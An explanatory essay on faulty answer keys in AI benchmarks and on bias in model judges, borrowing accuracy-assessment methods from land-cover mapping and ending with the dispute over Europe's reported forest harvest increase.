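AI researchers have known about faulty answer keys for years. MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many subjects, was once a standard measure of language models. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) mentions MMLU-Redux, a version with re-annotated questions, among earlier attempts to repair benchmarks. Leading models have passed 90% on MMLU, so even a small number of wrong answers in the key can account for many of their remaining failures.

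*Humanity's Last Exam* was meant to be much harder. Its makers offered the public rewards for finding mistakes. In April 2025 they removed the correctly reported errors and finalized the exam at 2,500 questions, according to Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* page. That July, FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for literature research, checked the biology and chemistry questions and judged about 29% of the answers to be wrong or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, which adds that experts had spent only a few minutes on each question. The number also depends on how reviewers settle disputes. On one health-focused part of the exam, the rate of expert disagreement was 18%, but rose to 25% if a single dissenting expert was enough to flag a question.

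The exam's filter, which removed questions that leading models could answer, probably increased the share of wrong keys, because a model that correctly answers a question with a wrong key is marked wrong, and the question stays in. Suppose 5% of the candidate questions have wrong keys and the models can answer 80% of the rest. Of every 100 candidate questions, the filter keeps the 5 with wrong keys and 19 good ones, so the share of wrong keys rises from 5% to 21%, and it would rise further with better models.

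*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) corrected the exam and retested seven models. Their scores rose by 7 to 10 points on average, and by 30 to 40 points on the items whose question or answer had been faulty. If the whole gain came from those items, they made up roughly a quarter of the exam. The exam's original makers have since released HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge. Artificial Analysis, a testing firm, now uses HLE-Diamond instead of the full exam in its main index (*Intelligence Benchmarking*). A careful review of a random sample of HLE-Diamond's questions would show roughly how many errors remain.

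Even a random sample can give a misleading error rate if the reviewers miss errors. Epoch AI, which runs the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, once had experts review a random subsample of its problems a second time, and they found errors in about 1 in 20. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version, described in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, addressed errors in 42% of the problems. The two reviews may have defined errors differently, but a gap this large suggests that the first missed many.

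Programming benchmarks use tests instead of an answer key. A model's code must pass every test, and the tests can be faulty too. For SWE-bench Verified, three experts reviewed each of 1,699 candidate tasks, and 500 were kept. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second audit, covering the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4%.

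The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that required details the task description did not specify. One test called a function by a name that was not in the instructions, so equally good code that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features the task description left out.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, then audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 tasks. AI agents and a researcher reviewed those tasks and found 200 broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while human engineers counted 249 (34.1%). OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

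Some of the faults in SWE-bench Pro raise scores. The engineers found that in 9.4% of the benchmark, the main problem was tests too weak to catch an incomplete solution. The best pass rate had reached 80.3%, so if about 30% of the tasks are broken, at least 10 points must come from broken tasks. A model could pass a broken task because the tests are weak, because it guesses the unstated details, or because it saw the original solution in training.

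### Why the choice of items to audit matters

Most of these audits began with tasks that a model had failed or a filter had flagged. This finds faults efficiently, but the fault rate among those tasks is much higher than in the whole benchmark. The 59.4% for SWE-bench Verified is 82 of the 138 tasks audited. Those 82 are about 16% of the full 500, and the true share is higher if any of the other 362 tasks are faulty.

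Ansari and colleagues had physicists audit six physics benchmarks. For the physics part of *Humanity's Last Exam*, they examined 98 questions, out of 202, that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt. In 86 of the 98, the question or the answer key was wrong. In 4 more, the grading program had rejected a correct answer. The model had made a real error in only 8.

We should expect high shares like this when a model is very accurate. For example, suppose a two-answer test has a key that is 95% right, and the key's errors are independent of the model's. If the model is 90% accurate, errors in the key cause 32% of its apparent failures. If the model is 99% accurate, errors in the same key cause 84% of them.

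An audit of failures cannot find questions on which the model and the key make the same mistake. In the opening example, the model repeats all 50 of the key's errors, and the key is right on all 50 questions the model appears to fail. Even a perfect audit of those failures would leave the score at 95% instead of the true 90%. To find shared errors, auditors also have to check a random sample of the answers marked correct.

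The score also depends on what auditors do with faulty questions. Ansari and colleagues removed the 86 faulty questions from the exam, and GPT-5.6-Sol's average score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. Some of that rise was automatic, because they had removed only questions that the model always failed. It might have failed some of them even if they had been repaired. A benchmark on condensed matter theory provides better evidence, because the physicists audited all 50 questions regardless of how the model had done, repaired 29, and removed only one. The score still rose from 61.0% to 87.2%.

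Grading programs sometimes reject a right answer because of its form. On one benchmark, a program marked P/(3√6) wrong because the key had the equivalent expression √6P/18. Map assessors have a similar problem when a map shows the right feature one pixel away from its true position. Tyukavina and colleagues describe a simulated map that was 93% accurate but scored 7.6% too low because of such shifts. A correction based on neighbouring pixels reduced the bias to 0.26%.

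### Agreeing on better labels

The simplest remedy is to ask several people and take the majority answer. If three graders each answer a two-choice question correctly 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 97.2% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, voting doesn't help. Tyukavina and colleagues cite research showing that majority labels give more biased estimates when the interpreters are fewer, less accurate or more alike in their errors.

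Many map makers prefer to have interpreters label each place independently, then discuss their disagreements until they reach a consensus. Interpreters can also mark the labels they are unsure of, so that an analyst can test how much those labels affect the result. Under the protocol, uncertain places should stay in the sample, because dropping them would leave only the easy ones.

This rule applies only partly to AI benchmarks. A patch of mixed woodland is still part of the map, however hard it is to label, but a question with missing information may have no right answer. Benchmark makers have good reason to repair or remove such a question, but much less reason to remove a well-posed one just because experts find it difficult.

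If relabelling everything costs too much, an evaluator can have the best available experts label a random subset. Suppose a model scores 86% on 10,000 questions by the ordinary key. On a random 300 of them, it scores 4 points higher by the experts' labels than by the ordinary key. The evaluator adds 4 points to the full score and reports 90%. If the key is wrong on 5% of the questions and its errors are independent of the model's, the correction has a standard error of about 1.3 points. The method also works when the model and the key share errors, because the experts' labels reveal them, but the experts must be nearly always right.

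### Correcting the score with a formula

An evaluator who knows how often the reference labels are wrong can work backwards from the apparent result. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a formula for this in 1978, to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Let s be the share of true members of a class that the reference labels correctly, and t the share of non-members that it labels correctly. If the class has true share p, its apparent share is:

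apparent share = ps + (1 − p)(1 − t)

Solving for p gives the correction:

p = (apparent share + t − 1) / (s + t − 1)

In Foody's rare-class example, the apparent share is 20.3%, and s and t are both 80%. The correction gives (0.203 + 0.80 − 1) / 0.60, or 0.003 / 0.60, which equals the true share of 0.5%.

But this result is very sensitive to t. If the evaluator believed t was 81%, the formula would give 2.1%, four times the truth. With 79%, it would give −1.2%, which is impossible. Random error grows as well, because the formula divides it by 0.60. With a sample of 1,000, an estimate of 0.5% would have a standard error of 2.1 points. Reducing that to 0.1 points would take about 450,000 labels, even if s and t were known exactly. Better labels are the only practical solution for a class this rare.

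The same algebra can correct a model's accuracy. If the apparent accuracy is 86% and the key is 95% right, the true accuracy is (0.86 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.90 = 90%. This works only if the model's errors are independent of the key's. If the model repeats all the key's errors, its apparent accuracy is 95%, and the formula gives 100% instead of 90%.

### Estimating accuracy when no labels are certain

Latent class analysis does not need a trusted set of labels. It treats the true answer as unknown and estimates each labeller's accuracy from how often the labellers agree with one another. Tyukavina and colleagues note that other disciplines have used it where nobody has perfect reference data.

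Estimating labellers' accuracy and the true share of each answer without a correct answer key usually takes at least three labellers. On two-answer questions, two labellers can produce four combinations of answers. The frequencies of these combinations must add up to 100%, so they provide only three independent facts. But there are five unknowns, namely the true share of one answer and each labeller's accuracy on each of the two answers. Three labellers provide seven independent facts for seven unknowns.

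A simpler version assumes that each labeller is equally accurate on both answers. Suppose a model agrees with the key on 86% of questions and with a human expert on 78%, while the expert and the key agree on 81.5%. Doubling each share and subtracting 1 gives 0.72, 0.56 and 0.63. If the labellers' errors are independent, each of these numbers is the product of two unknown values, one for each labeller in the pair. The model's value is the square root of 0.72 × 0.56 / 0.63, which is 0.8. Adding 1 and halving the result gives the model's accuracy, 90%. The same steps, which don't require knowing any correct answers, give 95% for the key and 85% for the expert.

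Shared errors spoil this method too. If the model repeats all the key's mistakes, the two agree on 95% of the questions, and the calculation puts the model's accuracy at 94.7% instead of 90%. It also puts the key's accuracy at 100.3%, which is impossible, so in this case the evaluator could tell that something was wrong. With weaker dependence between the errors, there might be no such sign.

### Putting the graders into the error bar

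Evaluators can also show how much a result depends on who did the labelling. Tyukavina and colleagues recommend several methods. The one that takes the least work is to divide the sample at random among the interpreters, so that each item is labelled only once. Suppose five graders each mark a random 200 of 1,000 answers, and give the model 80%, 84%, 86%, 88% and 92%. The average is 86%, and the usual formula for 1,000 answers gives a standard error of 1.1 points. But the five scores vary more than chance alone would explain, and the standard error calculated from their spread is 2.0 points.

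The wider error bar reflects differences among the five graders. It does not account for mistakes that all of them make, so it supplements the other methods but cannot replace them.

### When the model is better than its key

Map makers can usually get better reference labels by visiting the place or buying a more detailed image, but evaluators of the best AI models may have no human expert who is more accurate than the model. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) encountered this problem in October 2026. It collected 50 unpublished research problems from theoretical physicists, each of which would typically take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first seemed to get several wrong, but when the researchers consulted the experts, they found subtle errors in the experts' own solutions. After the corrections, Astra's answers to those problems were all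 right, and its final score was 49 out of 50.

Without those corrections, Astra would have lost marks for correct answers. In general, a key with errors favours models that make the same errors. On a two-answer test with a key that is 95% right, a model that is 99% accurate and makes independent errors scores about 94%. A worse model that copies the key's answers, including the wrong ones, scores 100%.

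The review in *TheoPhysEval* focused on cases where Astra and the experts disagreed, so it could have missed errors they shared. Shared errors are less likely here than on a multiple-choice test, because the answers are numbers that are hard to guess. Two people who independently arrive at the same long decimal are probably both right. But Chandra and colleagues say that some of the experts used AI tools to solve their problems, so not all the solutions were independent of AI.

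An expert who is told that a model got a different answer may accept it too readily, just as an image interpreter may be swayed by the map's label. OpenAI reduced this risk in its audit of SWE-bench Pro by having the engineers judge each task themselves before reading the automated analysis. For a disputed physics problem, a second expert could derive the answer without seeing either solution.

In mathematics, a computer can often provide a better reference. A proof checker is a program that tests whether every step of a formal proof follows from the accepted rules. It can check a proof that no person knew how to find. AI agents have solved the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and a formal version of the proof allowed a computer to check it even though the problem had no answer key.

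Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original question, since a proof of the wrong statement doesn't answer the question. This is much less work than checking the whole proof. The method also works only for claims that people can state formally, which leaves out most of what they ask AI models to do. And a model may have a correct argument but fail to write it in formal language, so an evaluator who accepts only checked proofs will underestimate how much mathematics the model can do.

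Executable tests are a weaker reference than proof checkers. They try a program on a limited number of cases, so a wrong program can pass. The SWE-bench audits also found many tests that would reject a correct program. Running a test is objective, but a person decided what it should check. OpenAI says the tests in these benchmarks came from open-source projects, whose developers wrote them to check one change, not to judge every possible solution. Tests written for evaluation should be more reliable. Running them on several correct solutions written in different ways, and on some deliberately broken ones, would show how often they reject correct programs and pass wrong ones.

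Evaluators can report a range of scores when neither experts nor computers can settle some of the questions. If a model matches the key on 80 of 100 questions, is clearly wrong on 12 and differs from the key on 8 unsettled ones, its score is between 80% and 88%, provided that none of the 80 matches are cases where the model and the key give the same wrong answer.

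## Can another AI model do the grading?

Human grading is slow and expensive, so evaluators often have a model judge, an AI model that grades another model's output, mark open-ended answers. A judge can mark thousands of answers in the time a person takes to read a handful. How far to trust those marks depends on the kind of mistakes the judge makes. Map makers have rules about this because the same problem affects their reference labels.

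Tyukavina and colleagues want the reference labels to come from people who didn't make the map. They describe three levels of independence. At the lowest, the map's producer tests it on part of its own training sample. At the middle level, interpreters on the mapping team label a separate sample without seeing the map's labels. At the highest, a separate organisation does the work. Their protocol advises against automated reference labels.

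A company that grades its new model with one of its older models would do badly on this scale. The two models probably learned from much of the same data, so they are likely to share some mistakes.

### How shared mistakes change a ranking

In *About the Pitfall of Erroneous Validation Data*, Radoux and Bogaert (2020) simulated how comparisons between maps change when the reference labels share a map's errors. They treated a detailed land cover map of southern Belgium as the truth and generated six less accurate maps from it. For each of the six, they made reference labels that repeated half of that map's errors and were otherwise correct. They also made reference labels whose errors were unrelated to those of any map. The table shows the apparent accuracy of the worst and best maps.

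| Reference labels | Worst map (truly 79.8%) | Best map (truly 93.3%) |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat half of the worst map's errors | 89.8% | 84.2% |
| Repeat half of the best map's errors | 77.3% | 96.7% |
| Unrelated errors, 90% accurate | 72.2% | 84.2% |

Each of the six maps ranked first when the reference labels shared its errors. Even the worst map then beat the best one, although its true accuracy was more than 13 points lower. The reference labels in the top and bottom rows are about equally accurate, and the best map scores 84.2% with both. The worst map scores 17.6 points higher in the top row than in the bottom row, purely because the reference labels in the top row share its errors.

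Much less sharing can reverse a ranking. Suppose a map has accuracy a, and the reference labels repeat a share h of its errors but are otherwise right. That map scores a + h(1 − a). A better map with accuracy b and unrelated errors is marked wrong where it is right and the reference is not, so it scores about b × [1 − h(1 − a)]. The ranking of the worst and best maps in the simulation reverses when h exceeds about 35%. For two AI models that are 88% and 90% accurate, it reverses when h exceeds only 9%.

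Unrelated errors lowered every map's score but did not change their order, even for two maps only 0.4 points apart. Tyukavina and colleagues add that errors that all the maps share equally do not affect a comparison either. A judge that only has to rank models can therefore be fairly inaccurate, as long as it has no more in common with one model than with another.

### Do judges favour their own output?

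A judge that gives its own answers high marks may be biased, or the answers may be good. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) separates the two explanations by comparing a judge's scores for its own responses with trusted assessments of the same responses. *Play Favorites* (2025) used a statistical model to control for quality and found that OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own output higher than its quality explained. GPT and Claude judges also tended to favour other models from the same family. But two weaker Claude models showed almost no preference for their own output, and Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, scored its own output too low.

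The size of the effect varies widely. *UDA* (2025) compared judges' ratings of their own answers with other judges' ratings on Arena Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests, and found differences from −38% to +90%. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found much smaller differences when three judges assessed smaller models from their own families. Compared with the other judges, the Gemma judge raised the Gemma model's win rate by 3.8%, the Llama judge raised the Llama model's by 2.6%, and the Qwen judge lowered the Qwen model's by 2.8%.

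Hiding the name of the model that wrote an answer does little to stop AI judges from favoring their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which used medical questions, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges ranked the same answer. Hiding the names removed only about 8% of this bias. Counting only first places would have missed the bias of the Qwen judge, which put its own answers first in fewer than 1% of its judgments but still ranked them higher than the other judges did.

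Blinding keeps the map's label from swaying a human interpreter, but a model judge may prefer its own writing even without recognising it. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites research connecting self-preference to perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a model finds a text. If a judge prefers text it finds predictable, it will prefer text like its own, whoever's name is on it. The paper also cites evidence that judges favour models that function similarly to themselves, so picking a judge from another company may not solve the problem.

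These studies used different judges, tasks and measures, and many of the models are now old, so their results are weak evidence of the size of the bias in any current judge. An evaluator has to measure that bias directly, which requires some human grades.

### Correcting the judge with a few human grades

Radoux and Bogaert tested whether a few trusted labels could make a large set of doubtful ones useful. Averaged over 48 combinations of maps and reference sets, the typical error in estimating a map's accuracy was 4.9 points with 800 doubtful labels alone, 3.3 with 100 trusted labels alone, and 2.9 with both. The trusted labels alone did better than both together in 12 of the 48 cases, where the map was very accurate and the doubtful labels were poor.

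The difference estimator applies the same idea with simpler arithmetic. It was used earlier to correct a faulty answer key with expert labels, and here the judge's verdicts take the place of the key. In an invented example, a judge passes 82% of a model's 20,000 answers. People then grade a random 400 of the 20,000 without seeing the judge's verdicts.

| | People: pass | People: fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
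| **Judge: pass** | 288 | 36 | 324 |
| **Judge: fail** | 8 | 68 | 76 |
| **Total** | 296 | 104 | 400 |

On these 400 answers, the judge passes 324, or 81%, and people pass 296, or 74%. The judge is therefore about 7 points too generous. Subtracting 7 points from its 82% on the full set gives a corrected estimate of 75%. In general:

estimate = average judge verdict on all answers + average of (human grade − judge verdict) on the sample

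Starting with the human grades gives the same result. The judge passes 81% of the sample and 82% of the full set, which suggests that the sample is slightly harder than the full set. Adding this 1-point difference to the 74% human pass rate on the sample gives 75%.

The standard error depends on how much the gap between human and judge varies from answer to answer. Counting a pass as 1 and a fail as 0, the gap is −1 for 36 answers, +1 for 8 and zero for the other 356. The two disagree on 44 answers, or 11%, and the average gap is −0.07. The variance is:

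0.11 − 0.07² = 0.105

Dividing the variance by 400 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 1.6 points. The human grades alone have a variance of 0.74 × 0.26, or 0.192, which gives a standard error of 2.2 points. Without the judge, the evaluator would need about 730 human grades to reach a standard error of 1.6 points.

Because the sample is random, the estimate is right on average whatever errors the judge makes, including a preference for its own output. But running the judge on 200,000 answers instead of 20,000 would hardly make the estimate more precise, because almost all the uncertainty comes from the 400 human grades.

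### Tuning the correction

The generalized regression estimator, or GREG, lets the evaluator rely less on a poor judge. It starts with the human pass rate and adds a fraction, λ, of the 1-point adjustment for the sample's difficulty. When λ is 1, GREG is the same as the difference estimator, and when λ is 0, the estimate is the human pass rate alone. The best value of λ is the covariance of the human grades and judge verdicts divided by the variance of the judge verdicts. Here that is 0.78, so the estimate is 74.8%, with a standard error just under 1.6 points.

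With pass/fail grades, a map maker would get the same answer from the error matrix. People passed 88.9% of the answers that the judge passed (288 of 324), and 10.5% of those it failed (8 of 76). Weighting these rates by the judge's shares of the full set gives:

(0.82 × 88.9%) + (0.18 × 10.5%) = 74.8%

This is the calculation that assessors use to estimate the area of a land cover class from a simple random sample.

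### From survey sampling to prediction-powered inference

Survey statisticians often have easily obtained information about a whole population, such as census records, but expensive measurements for only a sample. In 1976, Claes Cassel, Carl-Erik Särndal and Jan Wretman described the difference estimator, which uses the information about the whole population to make estimates from the sample more precise.

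Many machine-learning researchers know the idea from *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023). The method combines a large set of machine predictions with a small set of trusted labels. The paper calls the correction the "rectifier" and extends the method from averages to medians, regression coefficients and other quantities.

In one example, "Prediction-powered inference" estimates how much of the Amazon rainforest disappeared between 2000 and 2015. The data covered 1,596 parcels of land, with predictions from satellite images and trusted labels, many from field visits. Each of 100 trials kept the labels of a random subset and treated the other parcels as unlabelled. The predictions alone gave a narrow confidence interval that missed the true share of lost forest. With prediction-powered inference, 21 labels were enough to reject the hypothesis of no deforestation,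 compared with 35 when using the labels alone.

That hypothesis is easy to reject, since a single parcel known to have lost its forest would disprove it. The 40% saving is more informative than the test. In five other applications, including counts of spiral galaxies and a study of health insurance, the saving ranged from about 15% to 60%.

In March 2026, Mozer's *PPI is the Difference Estimator* proved the methods equivalent by setting out their formulas side by side. For an average, prediction-powered inference is identical to the 1976 estimator. A tuned version called PPI++ has the same formula as GREG. Mozer argues that the newer literature does not fully acknowledge this history, but the original paper did acknowledge part of it. In that paper, Angelopoulos and colleagues call their estimate of an average "the difference estimator" and cite Cassel's paper. Kawano and colleagues credit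 a 2024 paper by Fogliato and colleagues with first noting the correspondence.

The equivalence is useful because survey statisticians already know how to divide a limited labelling budget. Under Neyman's rule, for example, human graders would grade more answers from the groups where the judge's errors vary most. Survey statisticians usually estimate the average for a fixed set of answers, while users of prediction-powered inference usually estimate it for the larger population those answers were drawn from. The standard errors are nearly the same when there are many more judged answers than human grades.

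### How much labelling does it save?

*Quantifying uncertainty in area and regression coefficient estimation from remote sensing maps* (Lu, Bates and Wang, 2024) compares prediction-powered inference with the older methods that map makers already use. The task was to estimate deforestation in the Brazilian Amazon from a map of 4.4 billion pixels and 1,386 reference labels. Prediction-powered inference multiplied the effective number of labels by 1.8, and the error-matrix method of Olofsson and colleagues multiplied it by 1.9. Stratified sampling raised the figure to about 2.4, with or without prediction-powered inference. Prediction-powered inference therefore gave map makers little benefit in this task, though unlike the error-matrix method it also handles regressions.

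The number of human grades saved depends on r, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human grades across answers. With the best λ and many more answers graded by the judge than by humans, each human grade gives as much precision as 1 / (1 − r²) human grades would without the judge.

| Correlation between judge and people | What 400 human grades are worth |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 440 |
| 0.5 | 530 |
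| 0.7 | 780 |
| 0.9 | 2,110 |

The judge in the worked example has a correlation of 0.7. Large savings require a much higher correlation, and a judge that ranks whole models correctly may still grade single answers poorly.

Measured savings in AI evaluation are modest. The adjusted averages in the two trials by Kawano and colleagues were GREG estimates, so the errors given earlier can be converted into labels saved. On the benchmark questions, adjusting with the best predictor saved the equivalent of about a fifth of the sample. One of the weaker predictors saved about 5%, and the other saved almost nothing. A program can grade the answers to these questions, so the saving comes from running the model under test on fewer of them. That can still be worthwhile, since the paper reports that running a single model on HELM, a large benchmark suite, took $9,337 in fees in 2022.

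On PRISM, the dataset of human ratings, the adjustment saved roughly 30% of the ratings, with the help of the participants' recorded preferences.

### When the correction fails

**A judge can make different errors for different models**, so applying a single correction to all of them can preserve its bias. Suppose models A and B both have a true pass rate of 74%, but the judge is related to A and passes 82% of A's answers and 77% of B's. If the evaluator pools equal numbers of human grades for the two models, the average correction is 5.5 points. A then gets 76.5% and B 71.5%, a 5-point gap between equally good models. Mozer shows that more human grades do not reduce this bias. The evaluator can fix it by drawing a random sample of each model's answers and calculating a separate correction for each model.

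**People must grade a probability sample.** If they grade only answers that drew complaints, the judge might pass 60% of them and people 40%. Subtracting that 20-point difference from the judge's 82% pass rate on the full set would give an estimate of 62% instead of 75%. Grading more answers that drew complaints would not help, as with the biased PRISM samples described earlier. Mozer suggests checking whether the judge's verdicts are distributed similarly in the human-graded sample and the full set. Here the gap between 60% and 82% would expose the problem, but similar rates would not prove that the sample was random.

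**Mistakes by the human graders.** The method corrects the judge towards the human grades, even when those grades are wrong. This is one reason why the graders should not see the judge's verdicts. If the graders in the worked example had seen them and changed their own grades to match the judge's in half of the disagreements, the correction would shrink to 3.5 points. The estimate would rise to 78.5% and be less accurate, even though its standard error would fall from 1.6 points to 1.2.

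*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) points out that, with a weak judge, the untuned estimator can be less precise than the human grades alone. In the worked example, this happens once the judge and people disagree on more than about 20% of answers. At 25%, the standard error is 2.5 points, compared with 2.2 without the judge. The judge's verdicts would still correlate positively with the human grades, so Lu and colleagues are wrong to suggest that any positive correlation is enough. Tuning λ largely removes this risk. In a simulation by Lu and colleagues with a tuned estimator, 100 labels were worth 578 when a tenth of the map's pixels were labelled at random, and exactly 100 when all of them were.

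**A judge fitted to the same human grades.** An evaluator might rewrite the judge's instructions until its verdicts match the 400 human grades. The judge would then agree with people more often on those answers than on the other 19,600, so the correction would be too small. Song and colleagues call this reuse of data "double-dipping" and show that it makes confidence intervals too narrow. The simplest solution is to adjust the judge on one set of human-graded answers and calculate the correction on another. When human grades are scarce, the evaluator can split them into parts and calculate the correction on each part using a judge fitted to the other parts.

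**A judge that changes partway through.** Companies often update their models without notice, as Mozer warns. For example, the old version of the judge might grade the 400 sampled answers, and a stricter new version might grade the full set and pass 78%. The new version overstates the pass rate by only 3 points, but the evaluator subtracts the 7 points by which the old version overstated it, and reports 71% instead of 75%. The evaluator can prevent this by using the same version of the judge for all the answers. If the old version is no longer available, the evaluator can run the new one on the 400 answers too and recalculate the correction from the existing human grades.

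## When is a difference between two maps or two models real?

Governments want to know whether they are losing forest faster than before, and AI developers want to know whether a new model beats the old one. Subtracting one result from the other gives a difference that is affected by the errors in both and is usually much smaller than either result. Errors that hardly matter in a single map can therefore be larger than the difference between two.

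Suppose two maps of the same region, made ten years apart, each label 95% of pixels correctly as forest or not forest. Suppose also that their errors are independent and nothing on the ground has changed. A pixel seems to change whenever only one map is wrong. The first is wrong and the second right at 4.75% of pixels (0.05 × 0.95), and the reverse happens equally often, so 9.5% of the region seems to have changed.

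If 1% of the pixels really had changed, the maps would differ at 10.3% of them, and only about one in eleven of those differences would be real. Even if both maps were 99% accurate, false changes would outnumber real ones by two to one.

Errors that both maps share cancel when one map is subtracted from the other, and false gains and false losses partly cancel in the total area. The total is wrong when the method changes between the two dates. Suppose loggers clear 100,000 hectares every year. If an old algorithm detects 70% of that area and its replacement detects 90%, the maps show a 29% rise in logging even though the actual rate stayed the same.

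The remedy is to label a random sample of places at both dates and estimate the change from those labels. *Assessing Trends in Tree Cover Loss Over 20 Years of Data* (Weisse and Potapov, 2021) recommends using the map only to find where change is likely. An interpreter then inspects images of random points inside and outside those areas. Changes in the mapping method do not affect the resulting estimate.

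Using the same places at both dates also greatly reduces the random error. Suppose forest cover falls from 50% to 49% and nothing regrows. With a separate random sample of 1,000 sites for each date, the standard error of the difference is 2.2 percentage points, too large to detect a one-point fall. With the same 1,000 sites at both dates, about ten lose their forest and the rest don't change, so the standard error is only 0.3 points.

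### The dispute over Europe's forest harvest

In 2020, Ceccherini, Duveiller and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre reported a sudden increase in logging in *Abrupt Increase in Forest Harvested Area over Europe After 2015*. They used Global Forest Change, a map of yearly tree cover loss made from Landsat satellite images. They removed losses from fires and major windstorms, treated the rest as harvest, and counted the pixels in 26 EU countries. The harvested area per year was 49% larger in 2016–2018 than in 2011–2015, and biomass loss was 69% larger. Sweden and Finland accounted for more than half of the increase in area.

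Ceccherini and colleagues thought growing demand for wood was the most likely cause, though they said this was hard to prove. They warned that harvesting at this rate could hamper the EU's climate plans, which count on forests to absorb carbon.

Palahí, Valbuena and colleagues (2021) replied in *Concerns about reported harvests in European forests* that the map had changed more than the forests had. The group of more than 30 researchers included Peter Potapov, one of the map's producers. A better satellite, Landsat 8, had supplied images since 2013, and the map's producers had improved the detection algorithm, especially in 2015. The newer versions detected selective logging and other partial losses that earlier ones had missed. The map showed similar jumps in parts of Asia and North America over the same years.

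The critics also objected to counting pixels. Ceccherini and colleagues had checked for false detections but not for missed losses, and a loss the map missed before 2015 could appear later under the wrong year. Some of the supposed harvest was damage from insects in Spain and the Czech Republic, or from storms in Germany, Poland and Austria. According to international statistics, Europe's timber harvest had risen by only about 6%, mostly because of the recovery from the 2008–2012 recession.

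The original researchers responded in *Reply to Wernick, I. K. et al.; Palahí, M. et al.* (Ceccherini, Duveiller and colleagues, 2021). They pointed out that Landsat 8 could not explain a jump in 2016, three years after its images became available. Only 10 of the 26 countries had a statistically significant rise, whereas a purely technical cause should have affected them all. But they accepted that they had not measured how much loss the map had missed, so they drew a stratified random sample of 5,337 points in Sweden and Finland and labelled them from detailed images.

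| Sweden and Finland | Loss in 2011–2015 (million hectares) | Loss in 2016–2018 (million hectares) | Rise in yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting map pixels | 1.906 | 1.761 | 54% |
| Reference sample | 1.934 ± 0.136 | 1.568 ± 0.152 | 35% ± 16% |

In the sample, a pixel counted as harvested only if it had lost more than half of its tree cover. By that standard, user's accuracy for mapped loss fell from 84% to 75% between the two periods, because more of the marked pixels had been only partly cut. Ceccherini and colleagues concluded that the map's greater sensitivity explained about a third of the apparent rise and that the rest was real.

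On the same day in April 2021, Weisse and Potapov published their account of the map's history on Global Forest Watch, the website that distributes it. They confirmed that the map had become better at detecting loss, particularly from 2015, and more sensitive to selective logging in European forests.

### What the forest inventories showed

A second challenge came in 2022 from *Harvested area did not increase abruptly*, in which Breidenbach, Ellison and colleagues compared the map with more than 120,000 field observations from the national forest inventories of Finland and Sweden, whose crews regularly revisit about 44,000 plots. The share of real harvests and thinnings that the map detected jumped after 2015, while the area of final felling stayed fairly stable. When the researchers held the detection rate at its earlier level, the abrupt rise in harvested area disappeared.

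Breidenbach and colleagues calculated that the map had overstated the increase by 188% in Finland and 851% in Sweden. The map showed increases of 54% in Finland and 36% in Sweden, so the corrected increases would be roughly 19% and 4%. They also rejected the argument that a technical cause should affect every country. The map's algorithm is non-linear, so an update can cause a jump in one region but not in another.

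The two groups' reference data differ on how many losses the map missed. In the sample by Ceccherini and colleagues, producer's accuracy for loss was 83% and 84% in the two periods, but in the inventories, detection improved sharply. The way harvests were dated may explain some of the gap. Ceccherini and colleagues used Landsat data to decide the year of each harvest, and the map is also made from Landsat data. If the satellite record revealed some older losses only later, the sample's labels would have shared the map's error and reproduced part of the false rise.

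Breidenbach, Ellison and colleagues pursued this point in a later reply. Ceccherini and colleagues had said that they identified the harvests in aerial photographs and used Landsat only to determine the year. But a comparison of two periods depends on the year, and the margin of plus or minus 16 points does not cover dating errors.

The harvest dates in the inventories are also uncertain, because crews return to a plot only every five years and have to estimate when the trees were felled. Where the map also showed a loss, Breidenbach and colleagues replaced the crew's estimate with the map's year. They say that, if anything, this makes the map look more accurate than it is. They could not do the same for harvests that the map had missed, so those kept the crews' estimated dates.

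Even the original researchers accept that changes in how the map was made inflated their 49% figure. It is less certain whether clear-cutting in Sweden and Finland rose by a third or hardly at all. The inventories are the better evidence, because field crews can see whether trees have been felled, regardless of the algorithm the map makers use that year.

### Newer evidence on Europe's forests

*A European forest disturbance database for robust area estimation and map validation* (Senf, Wieland-Glasmann and colleagues, September 2026) provided the kind of reference data that the dispute had lacked. For nearly all of 35,000 sites in 35 countries, eleven interpreters determined whether and when the site had lost more than half of its canopy between 1985 and 2023. Senf and colleagues estimated that 26.5 million hectares were disturbed in 2001–2018. Five maps gave areas for the same period that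 ranged from 17.5 million hectares, in Global Forest Change, to 36.5 million.

The database shows disturbance in northern Europe rising by 0.02 to 0.09 percentage points per decade, from an average rate of a little over 0.8% of the forest per year. This slow increase is weak evidence against a sudden one in 2016, because the figures cover storms, fires and insects as well as logging, and the interpreters relied on Landsat. The statistical model also shrinks each year's estimate towards the country's average, which would flatten a real jump.

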